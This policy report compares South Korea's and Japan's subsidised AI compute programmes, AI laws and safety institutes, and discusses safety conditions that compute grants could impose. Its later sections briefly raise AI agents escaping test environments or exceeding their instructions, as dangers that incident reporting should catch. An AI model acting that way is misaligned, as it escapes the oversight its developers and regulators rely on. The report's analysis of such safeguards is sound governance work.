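The Ministry of Science and ICT, which runs most of Korea's AI policy, lends the remaining chips to companies, universities and research institutes that submit project proposals. Under the terms it announced for the first allocation, academic users pay nothing and small companies pay a small fraction of the market price. The largest loans of chips go to the teams in a national contest to build a Korean foundation model.

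### The contest for a national model

The ministry launched the contest in June 2025. The target was a language model that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Entrants had to design and train their own model from scratch instead of adapting a foreign one, and to let others use it. The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, Upstage and NC AI. It planned to drop the weakest team about every six months and give the rest more GPUs.

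In January 2026 the ministry dropped two contestants. NC AI had scored poorly, and Naver Cloud's model processed images with a component that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained, which the ministry ruled was not independent development. The ministry had not made clear beforehand how much borrowing was too much, though a rule against borrowed models makes sense in a programme meant to reduce foreign dependence. Other contestants faced similar accusations. The ministry then held an extra selection round, which brought in the startup Motif Technologies.

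The second evaluation, in August, had three parts. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) gives the scores the ministry released.

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4 |
| Expert assessment | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| User assessment | 25 | 17.6 | 5 |

The benchmark part combined 25 points for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international ranking of AI models, with 15 for tests by Korea's National Information Society Agency. Members of the public awarded 10 of the 25 user points. About 1,400 people applied to be judges. The ministry picked 200 at random, and 185 took part. Vice-minister Ryu Je-myung said their votes did not change the outcome (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*).

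Motif had by far the best score on the international index but finished last overall.

| Team | Model | Index score | What the ministry praised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | Technical ability | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | Use in the web portal Daum, work with a Korean chip company | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Mathematics, Korean, large commercial deployments | Advanced |
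| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Reliability and risk management | Advanced |

Ryu explained that Motif's model had done worse on usability and practical application. Motif objected and asked for its detailed scores and the criteria, as Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. The ministry defended its weighting, and by October only the other three teams remained.

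The scoring method helps explain how Motif could lose despite its clear lead on the index. The ministry has not published its formula, but if it scaled the index's 100 points down to 25, Motif's 16-point lead over LG would have shrunk to 4, which matches the gap in the benchmark part. A 5-point deficit among users would have more than offset that lead.

The ministry can reasonably prefer a model that businesses will use, and benchmarks can mislead because a developer can tune a model to a known test. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to check for this, and the firm found no sign of systematic memorisation. But the contest's stated target was 95% of world-leading performance, and the team that had come closest to it was eliminated. Ryu declined to publish each team's scores because doing so might harm the companies, so Motif's complaint is hard for outsiders to judge.

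Elimination is a serious penalty because each remaining team receives about 1,000 Nvidia B200s for the second half of 2026. The ministry estimates their rental value at ₩40 billion (about $30 million) per team. That works out to about ₩9,100 ($6.80) per GPU-hour, almost twice the winning Indian bids for the same chip. Raising the allocation from 768 GPUs per team costs the ministry almost nothing, because three teams with 1,000 each use slightly fewer chips than four teams with 768.

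The threat of losing the GPUs has probably pushed the teams to build bigger models quickly. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor, and its average score on 14 benchmarks rose by 32 percentage points, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지*. The government also plans to offer the whole population a free chatbot that runs on Korean models and has no usage limits, starting in December 2026, according to Kim (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*.

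### A second, much larger programme

By August 2026 the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was calling the contest's evaluation system outdated. The third evaluation, which will pick two finalists, slipped from the end of 2026 to February 2027. In October the ministry announced a separate ₩4.7 trillion ($3.5 billion) programme to build a frontier model, with ₩3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and ₩800 billion for training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

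The GPU budget comes to ₩390 million (about $290,000) per chip, three and a half times what the state paid per GPU in 2025. It presumably covers much more than the chips, such as buildings, power and running costs. The government will invest the money as equity, and the companies must match it with private funds. The ministry plans to invite applications as soon as parliament passes the 2027 budget and to choose recipients around February, according to 이 (2026), *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

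Ryu argued that lending companies 1,000 GPUs each would never close the gap with the leaders. He said competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, and he aims instead for a model close to China's best open models (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). This goal is more believable than the 95% target.

But it leaves the contest without a clear purpose. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to choose the frontier model once it exists. Bae answers that many industries need cheaper, specialised models. That is true, but most of those can be made with fewer than 1,000 GPUs. Ryu has not decided how to support the two finalists after February. A company that spent its own money to win is entitled to ask what it will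 receive, and future contestants will take the answer into account.

### The computing centre that nobody bid for

Korea's planned National AI Computing Center belongs to a joint company of the state and private investors. The government first sought partners in early 2025, and two tenders closed in May and June without a single bid. Companies objected mainly to three terms:

- Public bodies would own 51%, so private investors would put up almost half the capital without gaining control.
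- The state could make the private partners buy out its stake, which left them with the losses if the centre did badly.
- Korean-made chips had to supply half of the computing power by 2030, although few customers had software that ran on them.

In September 2025 the government tried again, cutting the public stake to below 30%, dropping the buyout clause and removing the quota for Korean chips. This time it received one bid, from a group led by Samsung SDS. The group includes Naver Cloud, Kakao, KT and Samsung Electronics (안, 2026, *해남서 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공⋯AI고속도로 구축 본격화*).

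The changes made the project possible, but they moved risk to the taxpayer and reduced the state's influence over how the centre operates. With only one bidder, the government also had little chance to bargain for cheaper compute. Instead of a quota, Korean chipmakers will get a research zone where they can test their chips, and the centre will adopt those that work well. This supports the chip industry better than a quota would, because customers don't have to use hardware that may fail.

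The joint company was founded in June 2026 and broke ground in Haenam, in the far south-west, on 3 August. The centre will cost ₩2.5 trillion and should open in 2028 (박, 2026, *'AI 고속도로' 깐다…삼성SDS 주도 국가AI컴퓨팅센터 착공*). Its target is 15,000 advanced AI chips. Some service should start in 2027 from an existing Samsung SDS data centre (서, 2026, *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*). The ministry has also promised to help the centre find early customers, which suggests that it doesn't take demand for granted.

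### Announced GPUs and working ones

Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply 260,000 GPUs to South Korea, the largest figure in Korean announcements. About 210,000 of those are for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver to use in their own businesses, and public programmes account for far fewer.

| Public programme | GPUs | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First purchase, 2025 | About 13,000 | Bought; ministry lends most of them to users |
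| Second purchase, 2026 budget | About 15,000 | Funded; number installed unclear |
| National AI Computing Center | 15,000 | Under construction, due in 2028 |
| Frontier programme | 10,000 | Planned for 2027; no recipient chosen |

These add up to 53,000 GPUs, but nearly half belong to projects that haven't installed any yet. The contest teams have about 3,000 (6% of the total). It is unclear how heavily other borrowers use theirs. Like India, Korea therefore has a gap between the GPUs announced and those in use, though it knows more about its biggest users because it tests their models every few months.

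### What the AI Basic Act requires

The AI Basic Act supports the AI industry and sets duties for three kinds of AI. It applies to foreign companies if their activities affect Korean users or the Korean market, but exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

| Kind of AI | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | Systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed areas | Risk management, explanations, human oversight, user protection, records |
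| Generative | Systems that produce text, sound, images or video | Tell users that they are dealing with AI; label the output |
| High-performance | The most advanced models, trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report results to the ministry |

The high-impact areas include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport, hiring, loans, school assessment and decisions about public services, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the Act. A company must check in advance whether its system qualifies and can ask the ministry to confirm. It should also try to assess the system's effect on people's rights. This assessment isn't compulsory, but Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* says public bodies must favour products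 that have one; this could matter more than a fine to a company that sells to the state.

The law's high-impact list is long, but the government counts only fully automated systems as high-impact, and in January 2026 it said that no domestic service qualified, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. A bank whose software rejects a loan application can avoid the duties if an employee approves the rejection, even if that employee nearly always agrees with the software.

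The labelling duties apply much more widely. A deepfake must always carry a notice that people can see or hear, and a video must display a logo throughout, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Artistic works can use a less intrusive notice.

### Does any model meet the threshold?

The safety duties apply to a model only if it reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, uses state-of-the-art technology and poses a serious risk to people's lives, safety or rights. The ministry said in September 2025 that no model, Korean or foreign, met this standard, though it expected some to do so soon (Asia Business Daily). It still held this view when the Act took effect.

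The claim was doubtful for foreign models even then, since outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4 well above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Today's leading models probably exceed that level too. The ministry may have thought that Grok 4 did not meet one of the other criteria, or it may have lacked reliable figures, because developers rarely publish their training compute. It is unclear whether the ministry has since told any company that the duties apply.

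The Korean models almost certainly fall below the Korean law's compute threshold. A B200 performs about 9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 768 of them running for six months perform about 1.1 × 10²⁵, a ninth of that threshold. A team would have to add thousands of its own GPUs to reach it. But 1.1 × 10²⁵ is slightly above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A Korean company could therefore train a model on state GPUs and have no safety duties at home, but have to notify the European Commission if it sold the model in Europe.

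The frontier programme's 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 130 days, even if they were no faster than B200s. So the first Korean model subject to the safety duties may be one that the government partly owns.

### Small fines, not yet in force

The ministry can inspect a company's premises, demand documents and order it to stop a violation. The maximum fine is ₩30 million (about $21,000), which is less than the ministry's price for four hours of GPU support for one contest team.

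The fine covers three violations: failing to tell users about the use of AI, failing to appoint a Korean representative when a foreign company needs one, and disobeying an order from the ministry. A company that neglects risk management or human oversight can therefore be fined only after the ministry has investigated and issued an order, and the company has disobeyed it. The order is a stronger sanction than the fine because it can halt a practice that earns far more than ₩30 million. Even so, a large company might decide to pay the fine, which it would not do if the fine were 3% of worldwide turnover, as in the EU. Japan's AI law is more lenient than Korea's and has no penalties.

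The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not impose fines and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of rights. The period ends in January 2027. So in early December the Act's penalty had not yet been applied, and no publicly known system was subject to its two strictest sets of duties.

### The AI Safety Institute

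Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory that gave it engineers, administrators and computers from the start. The safety institute studies AI risks, develops tests and represents Korea in the international network of AI safety institutes.

The Act names the institute in Article 12, according to the official index of the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). The British and American institutes have no such legal basis. Being named in law makes the institute's budget easier to defend and makes it harder for a new minister to close the institute quietly. It also gives the institute a recognised role in advising the ministry on the safety duties. But the protection is limited, because Article 12 permits but does not require the minister to run an institute.

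The institute also cannot require developers to give it access to a model. Only the ministry can investigate, and only when it suspects a violation. If the ministry thinks no model meets the high-performance standard, it has no breach of the safety duties to investigate, and the institute has to ask developers for access, as its British counterpart does. The institute's statutory status would add much more if the law let it test any model that might meet the standard, including to find out whether the model does.

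The institute's limited independence is another weakness. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* notes that the science minister is responsible for AI policy, for enforcing the Act and for the institute. The minister also runs the model contest and will oversee the frontier programme. If the institute found a serious danger in the winning model, it would be reporting it to the minister who had funded that model. A duty to publish its findings would make such a result harder to hide.

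### Objections from both sides

Companies complain most about uncertainty. The technology trade association CCIA (2025) asked for more precise definitions and a clearer way of deciding which systems are high-impact. The American think tank ITIF objected to "blunt regulatory mandates", including the compute threshold, in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). The ministry responded by consulting widely, adding the other two tests to the threshold, publishing guidelines and delaying the fines. It also accepts compliance with some existing laws, such as the one on digital medical products, as compliance with the Act.

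This addressed much of the industry's criticism, especially of the threshold, which costs companies nothing if their models fall below it. The complaint about unclear definitions is stronger, because a startup can't easily budget for duties when it doesn't know whether they apply, and asking the ministry takes time.

On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, asked for a longer grace period because the detailed standards were still unsettled, according to the newspaper Electronic Times. Small companies and startups also said they weren't ready. The ministry could extend the grace period for the high-impact duties until it settles the standards. It has less reason to delay fines for failing to label deepfakes, since those rules are already detailed and easy to comply with.

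Critics on the other side think the Act protects too few people. Minbyun, an association of human rights lawyers, objected that the "users" the Act protects are often the hospitals, banks and employers that buy an AI system, not the patients and job applicants it is used to assess. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* adds that a company using someone else's AI needs no separate safeguards if the developer has already met its obligations. This spares small businesses from repeating work, but a developer can't check how a hospital uses its product, for example on a night shift with only one nurse.

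Unlike EU law, the Act does not ban any use of AI outright. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports further criticism from November that the Act offers too little help in deciding who is liable, or in compensating victims, when an AI agent acting on its own causes an accident.

Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's deputy minister for AI policy, said the Act started from "the most basic level of global consensus", as quoted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Starting small is defensible if the government later fills the gaps. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 require public bodies to consider AI products first when buying and expand support for people who struggle to use AI, according to the newspaper Edaily, but neither change gives a rejected job applicant the right to an explanation or a way to challenge the decision.

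## Japan: subsidised model training and a law without penalties

Japan pays part of the computing bills of companies and universities that train AI models. Its main programme is GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) started in February 2024 with NEDO, a public agency that funds industrial research. The following year parliament passed an AI law that tells businesses to cooperate with the government. The law does not provide for fines, even delayed ones like South Korea's.

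### Subsidies for clouds and for their customers

The government began by paying for more hardware. In slides on its 2023 supplementary budget, 杉之尾, a METI official, said Japan had an overwhelming shortage of AI computing power. The budget included ¥116.6 billion (about $780 million at ¥150 to the dollar) for private clouds. It also provided ¥40 billion to expand ABCI, the public AI supercomputer at the research institute AIST, and ¥29 billion to support AI developers.

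METI soon allocated most of the cloud money. It offered up to ¥72.5 billion to five projects, including ¥50.1 billion for the internet company Sakura Internet, on condition that AI developers could use the supercomputers for at least three years (Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide 72.5 B. Yen for Supercomputers for AI* (2024)).

GENIAC then helps developers pay for cloud time. METI's fourth-round rules forbid recipients to buy computing time from public research institutes, which appears to rule out ABCI. Recipients therefore rent from commercial clouds, some of which the state helped to build. Public money may thus pay for the same GPU twice, once when the cloud company buys it and again when a GENIAC recipient rents it.

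The rules don't require a Japanese supplier. METI (2024) referred second-round applicants to an Amazon service, and on the latest application form, applicants who plan to pay in foreign currency give the exchange rate they expect. Some of the subsidy can therefore go to American cloud companies, although one of GENIAC's aims is to reduce dependence on foreign AI.

### How a round works

In an early round, METI divided its supply of H100s into fixed blocks. The largest standard block in its instructions to applicants was 400 chips for six months, or about 1.75 million GPU-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that is enough for a training run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

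Since the third round, applicants have had to find a supplier and agree a price themselves. They can choose chips that suit their project, but a large company can probably negotiate a better price than a startup. The terms of the fourth round come from NEDO's *「ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業／競争力ある生成 AI 基盤モデル開発（GENIAC）」の公募要領* (2026) and METI's draft research plan.

| | Fourth round, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who can apply | Japanese companies, universities and similar bodies with a research base in Japan; foreign partners can join if the project needs them |
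| What they can build | A model from scratch, a further-trained version of any existing model, or a fine-tuned version of a Japanese one |
| State's share of eligible costs | Half for large companies, two-thirds for medium-sized, small and new ones |
| Length | Six months, or up to a year for a model built from scratch and tried out with users |
| Budget | About ¥10 billion, with no limit per project |

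Japan has looser rules than Korea on foreign components, and lets a team start from an American or Chinese model and train it further. This makes sense for a programme with small grants, because most recipients couldn't afford to build a competitive general model from scratch.

Jiji Press's *Japan to Provide 8.4 B. Yen in Aid for Generative AI Development* (2024) reported that the first recipients, seven organisations including the University of Tokyo and the startup Sakana AI, would use the machines "virtually for free". A startup with a ¥900 million bill now has to pay ¥300 million itself, which discourages waste but may exclude teams without investors.

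METI reviews the applications first, and NEDO then reviews them with outside experts. They look at the novelty of the idea, the performance target, the team's experience and its results in any earlier round. Applicants get extra points for trying out the model with users, and more if those users are abroad. They can also get points for promising to raise wages, but the published criteria include none for safety testing.

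On 4 June 2026, METI and NEDO chose 16 projects (METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026)). If the projects share the whole budget, they will receive an average of ¥625 million ($4.2 million) each, about a seventh of the value of the GPUs that each remaining team in the Korean contest has for half a year.

### What recipients owe in return

Recipients keep the intellectual property and don't have to publish their models, data or code. They must share what they learned as far as they can, for example in a blog post or a talk, and describe the results of any trial with users. METI's draft research plan also requires recipients to run regular performance tests, send the results to METI and NEDO during the project, and publish a final set afterwards.

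Recipients must also answer METI's questions about outside AI models they used, for example to generate training data, and cooperate as fully as possible when METI requests information about their own model.

For five years after the project, recipients report annually on their efforts to commercialise the results. If they make money from the results, NEDO can ask for some or all of the subsidy back. It can also cancel a grant and demand repayment with a surcharge if an applicant lied.

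NEDO's strictest technical condition requires recipients to guard against leaks of their core technology. They must restrict access to it, try to keep the employees who know it, and get confidentiality promises from those who leave. A recipient can lose the grant if NEDO finds these precautions inadequate and the recipient ignores a request to improve them. The call has no similar condition on testing a model for dangerous abilities. NEDO rewards safety work separately, through a competition with ¥800 million in prizes. One category covers ways to find and reduce the risks of generative AI, with a first prize of ¥70 million (NEDO (2026)).

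### What the projects have produced

GENIAC's first three rounds supported 53 projects, counting repeat winners each time they won. The projects produced models for self-driving cars, drug discovery, customer service and live interpreting. METI reports that one model with 100 billion parameters, trained from scratch, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. Another team reportedly outperformed the older GPT-4 with two smaller models that cost under ¥100 million. These are good results for the money, but OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o several times.

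According to MIC, the communications ministry, about 150 local governments were using PLaMo, a language model that the company Preferred Networks developed with GENIAC's support, by September 2025. Similar usage figures for the other models would show much more about GENIAC's value than their benchmark scores do.

The closest thing to an independent assessment is an interim evaluation by a working group of the Industrial Structure Council (2026), which advises METI. The working group's members gave the fund that pays for GENIAC average marks of 2.4 to 2.8 out of 3. These marks are a poor guide to GENIAC itself, because the fund also supports the chipmaker Rapidus with up to about ¥2.4 trillion.

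Of the 29 finished projects in the category that contains GENIAC and other computing projects, 22 (76%) had met their targets, slightly below the fund's overall goal of 80%. Successful GENIAC recipients included the AI company ABEJA, the startup Stockmark and the University of Tokyo. A public research organisation that tried to build an open Japanese model on the scale of GPT-3 missed its target. METI blamed external events for the missed targets across the fund, but outsiders can't check this because the detailed assessments are confidential.

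Applicants propose their own targets, and although reviewers look for demanding ones, a cautious team can succeed more easily than an ambitious one. One evaluator, Atsushi Akisawa, argued that the fund should measure gains in technology and competitiveness instead of counting the projects that met their goals. Another, Hideki Wakabayashi, wanted it to consider sales and profits. METI replied that company finances were confidential, but it could publish combined sales for each round without identifying any company.

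Wakabayashi also thought the selection tended to favour large companies, which METI denied. He was one of the fund's sharpest critics, though he had attended all 15 meetings of the council that shapes METI's chip and digital strategy. About six months before the evaluation came out, NEDO (2025) had sought a contractor to study how to get the most out of GENIAC. That study would be a good opportunity to compare winners with similar unsuccessful applicants, which is the best way to find out what the subsidy changed.

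### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Japan's AI Promotion Act, as it is usually called, became law on 4 June 2025 and took full effect that September. Most of its provisions direct the government to support AI through research, training, education and shared computing facilities. An AI headquarters coordinates this work. The prime minister chairs it, and every other minister is a member.

Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related* (2025) gives the wording of the few articles that matter most to developers.

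| Article | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures | Any specific safety duty |
| 13 | The government issues guidelines in line with international norms | A duty to follow them |
| 16 | The government studies cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then gives guidance, advice and information or takes "other necessary measures" | A power to enter premises, demand documents or give orders |
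| 25 | The AI headquarters can ask companies and others for help when it finds this particularly necessary | A penalty for refusing |

The law firm Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor I Japan* (2025) considers the responsibilities in Article 7 non-binding, despite their strict wording. The Legal 500's *Japan Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise finds no specific obligations or penalties for business. When the duty is to cooperate with a voluntary guideline, a company can argue that it has done so by considering the advice and deciding against it.

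It is less clear whether officials can punish businesses by naming them publicly. AI CERTs, a training company, claims the government can name those that don't cooperate, but no article of the law expressly allows this. The government could argue that naming a company counts as providing information or as another necessary measure under Article 16. But a company that lost customers as a result might challenge that reading in court, so an explicit power with a right of reply would be fairer and easier to use.

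The Act therefore has no penalties, but it gives officials a legal basis for looking into a harmful AI product, which India's guidelines do not. Other Japanese laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and fraud, still apply to AI and carry penalties.

### The basic plan and the guidelines

The Act requires a national AI plan, and the cabinet adopted the first on 23 December 2025. According to the AI company TIMEWELL, the plan includes more than ¥1 trillion of investment and generative AI tools for 100,000 public servants. These are mainly government promises rather than requirements for developers.

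The AI Guidelines for Business, which METI and the communications ministry first published in 2024, before the Act, contain more detailed expectations for developers. They also cover companies that provide or use AI services. Developers are expected to handle training data properly, check for bias, protect their systems from attack, keep records and explain a model's limits to its users. Developers of the most advanced systems are also expected to follow a code that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, which includes testing before release.

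A new version of the guidelines came out on 31 March 2026. TIMEWELL describes it as the first to deal explicitly with AI agents and "physical AI", such as robots. It has 42 pages of main text and 185 pages of annexes. A developer can ignore the guidelines without breaking the Act, but a large customer can make parts of them binding by writing them into a contract.

### The Japan AI Safety Institute

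The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. Several ministries take part in its work. Its director, Akiko Murakami, came from industry.

J-AISI has concentrated on showing companies how to test their own products. In September 2024 it published a guide to evaluating AI safety, which covers topics such as toxic output, misinformation, privacy and robustness. A second guide explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The institute also maintains an English overview of national policy, the *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

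This help is useful to an ordinary business adding a chatbot to its website, but it gives the public less information about the most powerful models than the British institute's published test results do. J-AISI has also worked on joint tests with its foreign counterparts, including one of how well models' safeguards work in different languages. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Japanese, and foreign developers have less reason to check.

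The government wants the institute to grow to about 200 people, which TIMEWELL compares to the size of the British institute. It is unclear how far recruitment has got. Specialists who can test a frontier model are scarce, and AI companies can pay them more than a public agency can.

Growth alone would not give the institute access to models. The AI Promotion Act does not mention J-AISI, whereas South Korea's law names its own institute. Ministers could ask J-AISI to examine a case under Article 16, but the developer could refuse to hand over the model. J-AISI's best opportunity may be GENIAC, since METI already requires recipients to submit performance results. J-AISI could test the same models for safety if METI made that part of the programme.

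### Does reputation do the work of a fine?

Supporters of Japan's approach argue that companies there follow official advice without the threat of a penalty. Officials have long used "administrative guidance", in which a ministry asks, rather than orders, a company to change its behaviour. The company has reason to agree because it may later need the ministry's goodwill for a licence or subsidy, and a public dispute with the government can worry its customers and banks.

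This argument is plausible for Japanese companies that deal with the same ministry for decades. It also applies to GENIAC, because a startup that hopes to win another round has good reason to answer METI's questions. But under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, compliance with guidance is voluntary, and officials may not treat a company worse for refusing. The pressure therefore depends partly on companies fearing retaliation that the law forbids.

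The argument is much weaker for the foreign companies that build the most advanced models, because they don't need grants from METI and Japan is only one of their markets. Two disputes show how hard it is to judge the effect of a request. In October 2025 the government asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright after its video generator Sora 2 produced clips that resembled famous anime characters. In January 2026 it asked X to deal with the chatbot Grok generating sexualised images of real people.

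Both companies tightened their rules, but neither case proves that Japanese guidance works. OpenAI had already promised rights holders more control by the time a minister made the request public, and it was also under pressure from Hollywood. X faced investigations and bans in other countries, some of which could impose large fines, and Japan may have benefited from those penalties. It is also unclear whether either request formally relied on Article 16, so the cases are weak evidence about the Act itself.

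Both problems were also easy to see, because users posted the results online. Publicity works poorly against a hidden danger, such as a model that helps with cyberattacks or an AI agent that escapes from a test. The Act doesn't require companies to report such incidents, so the government may never learn of them.

The government could cheaply test its theory that companies will follow advice without penalties by publishing a yearly list of its Article 16 studies, the advice it gave and whether each company followed it. The Act requires the government to review how the law is working and change it if necessary. If the list showed that foreign developers ignored advice that Japanese companies followed, the first change should be a power to demand information, with a fine for refusing.

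## Whether subsidised compute can carry enforceable safety conditions

A developer that accepts subsidised compute normally signs a contract with the state or with the body that runs the programme. The state can put safety duties in that contract without passing a law, and can stop paying if the developer breaks them. Ordinary grants already work this way. Not-for-profit Law's *Commonwealth Standard Agreement* (2025) explains that Australia's standard federal grant contract can require recipients to follow particular policies or industry standards, and that the government can reduce, suspend or end the grant.

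Compute is suited to enforceable safety conditions because it is "trivial to meter and to deny", according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that advanced training needs many chips, which are detectable in large numbers and supplied by only a few companies. These arguments usually support laws that would cover every large user of compute, whereas conditions on a subsidy cover only the users who apply for it.

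### What the contract could require

| Condition | Example | How the funder can check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | No work on offensive hacking tools | Compare the project plan with invoices and job records | What the chips were actually computing |
| Security | Few employees can copy the model's weights | Have an outsider inspect access controls and logs | A breach between inspections |
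| Testing by a safety institute | Access to the model 30 days before release | Ask the institute when it got access | Dangers that nobody tested for |
| Incident reports | A report within 72 hours if an AI agent exceeds its instructions | Compare reports with tamper-resistant logs | Incidents the developer never noticed |
| Publication | A public summary of test results | Read it | Results the developer left out |
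| Equity | Shares for the state | Look at the share register | Anything about safety, unless the shares carry a right to information |

A testing condition is easiest to enforce if it requires an action rather than a result. Experts would disagree about whether a developer had met a condition that the model be safe. If the condition is that the developer must give the institute access 30 days before release and answer every severe finding in writing, an official can establish a breach by checking the access and release dates and the developer's written answers.

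A requirement to use a fixed share of compute for safety is much harder to check. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that enforcing it requires a meaningful distinction between running models for customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. One experiment can belong to two of these categories, as when training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. The paper cites an Anthropic estimate that about 6% of research compute went to safety. That estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week, and one made by a grant officer from cloud invoices would be less accurate.

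Some conditions also conflict with each other. A funder that requires recipients to publish their models' weights can't recall a dangerous model later, so it is better to require them to publish test results. A state that takes equity in a recipient has a reason to want an early release, because a delay lowers the value of its shares.

### What the state can do about a breach

Suspension is the fastest remedy, since the funder or its cloud provider can cut off access within hours. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a pause usually delays the run rather than ruining it. But once the model is finished, a suspension no longer harms the developer, who can release the model anyway.

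The state can still demand repayment after training ends, but a startup that has spent its grant on GPU-hours may not have the money. Holding back part of the payment is safer. Suppose a company spends C$3 million on compute in a year and the state refunds 80% in four equal instalments. If the state keeps the last instalment until the institute has had access to the model, the company has C$600,000 at stake, about 20 times the maximum fine under South Korea's AI law.

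Excluding a company from future rounds matters most where companies apply repeatedly, as they do in Japan's GENIAC programme. It does little to a startup that has already found private investors.

No company will accept conditions that cost it more than the subsidy is worth. Giving up India's 40% discount raises a startup's compute bill by two-thirds, while giving up an 80% refund multiplies it by five. The state can also set stricter conditions when applicants are queueing. India appears to have about 20,000 subsidised GPUs without a user, and strict conditions on all subsidised GPUs could leave even more idle.

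The contract should also require developers to keep reporting incidents after their subsidised compute ends, because a developer may finish training in six months and sell the model for years. GENIAC's recipients already report on commercial results for five years after their projects end, and a similar clause could cover safety.

### What published terms ask for

Terms for shared research computers concentrate on users, data and accounts. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers a network of American research computers, makes each project's leader responsible for its users and for ensuring that none of them is under a federal research-security ban. The organisations that provide the computers have a strong remedy, since they can suspend or terminate access. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* required applicants to describe restrictions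 such as those on export-controlled code or private health data.

The National Research Platform's *NRP AUP*, the user policy of another shared American system, forbids use for financial gain or any unlawful purpose. It also requires users to immediately report any known or suspected security breach or misuse of their access. This duty would need little rewriting to cover an AI agent that breaks out of its test environment.

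In Britain, Isambard's *Schedule 1* requires the grant holder to follow all applicable ethical, legal and regulatory requirements, and names laws on data protection, bribery, fraud, equality and modern slavery. Britain has no law on testing frontier models, so the clause can't make grant holders comply with one. If parliament passed one, the clause would cover it without a change to the contract. Isambard's project description lists AI safety research among the purposes of the public grant for the machine. This gives safety researchers a claim to computing time, but puts no duty on somebody training a chatbot there.

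| Programme | Main duties on recipients | Closest thing to a safety duty on the model |
|---|---|---|
| ACCESS, United States | Vet users and follow the operators' instructions | No users under research-security bans |
| National Research Platform, United States | Protect accounts; no commercial or unlawful use | Immediate reports of security breaches |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | Follow ethical, legal and regulatory requirements | The same clause, if ethics rules or a future law cover the model |
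| GENIAC, Japan | Test performance, report progress, protect core technology | Cooperation when the ministry asks about the model |
| AI Compute Access Fund, Canada | Submit claims, annual reports and financial statements | A risk assessment in the application |

GENIAC's clause on protecting core technology comes closest to an enforceable technical condition. It protects Japanese companies' secrets rather than the public, but an official who can judge whether a company protects its secrets could also judge whether it handed over a model for testing.

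A state can also buy safety work directly. The *Grant Funding Agreement* from DSIT, the British science department, is a standard contract for researchers it funds under the Alignment Project. In July 2025, Canada's safety institute, in partnership with its British counterpart, agreed to put C$1 million into research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This funding pays researchers who already want to work on safety, but it doesn't change what a company does with a subsidised model.

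### Canada's AI Compute Access Fund

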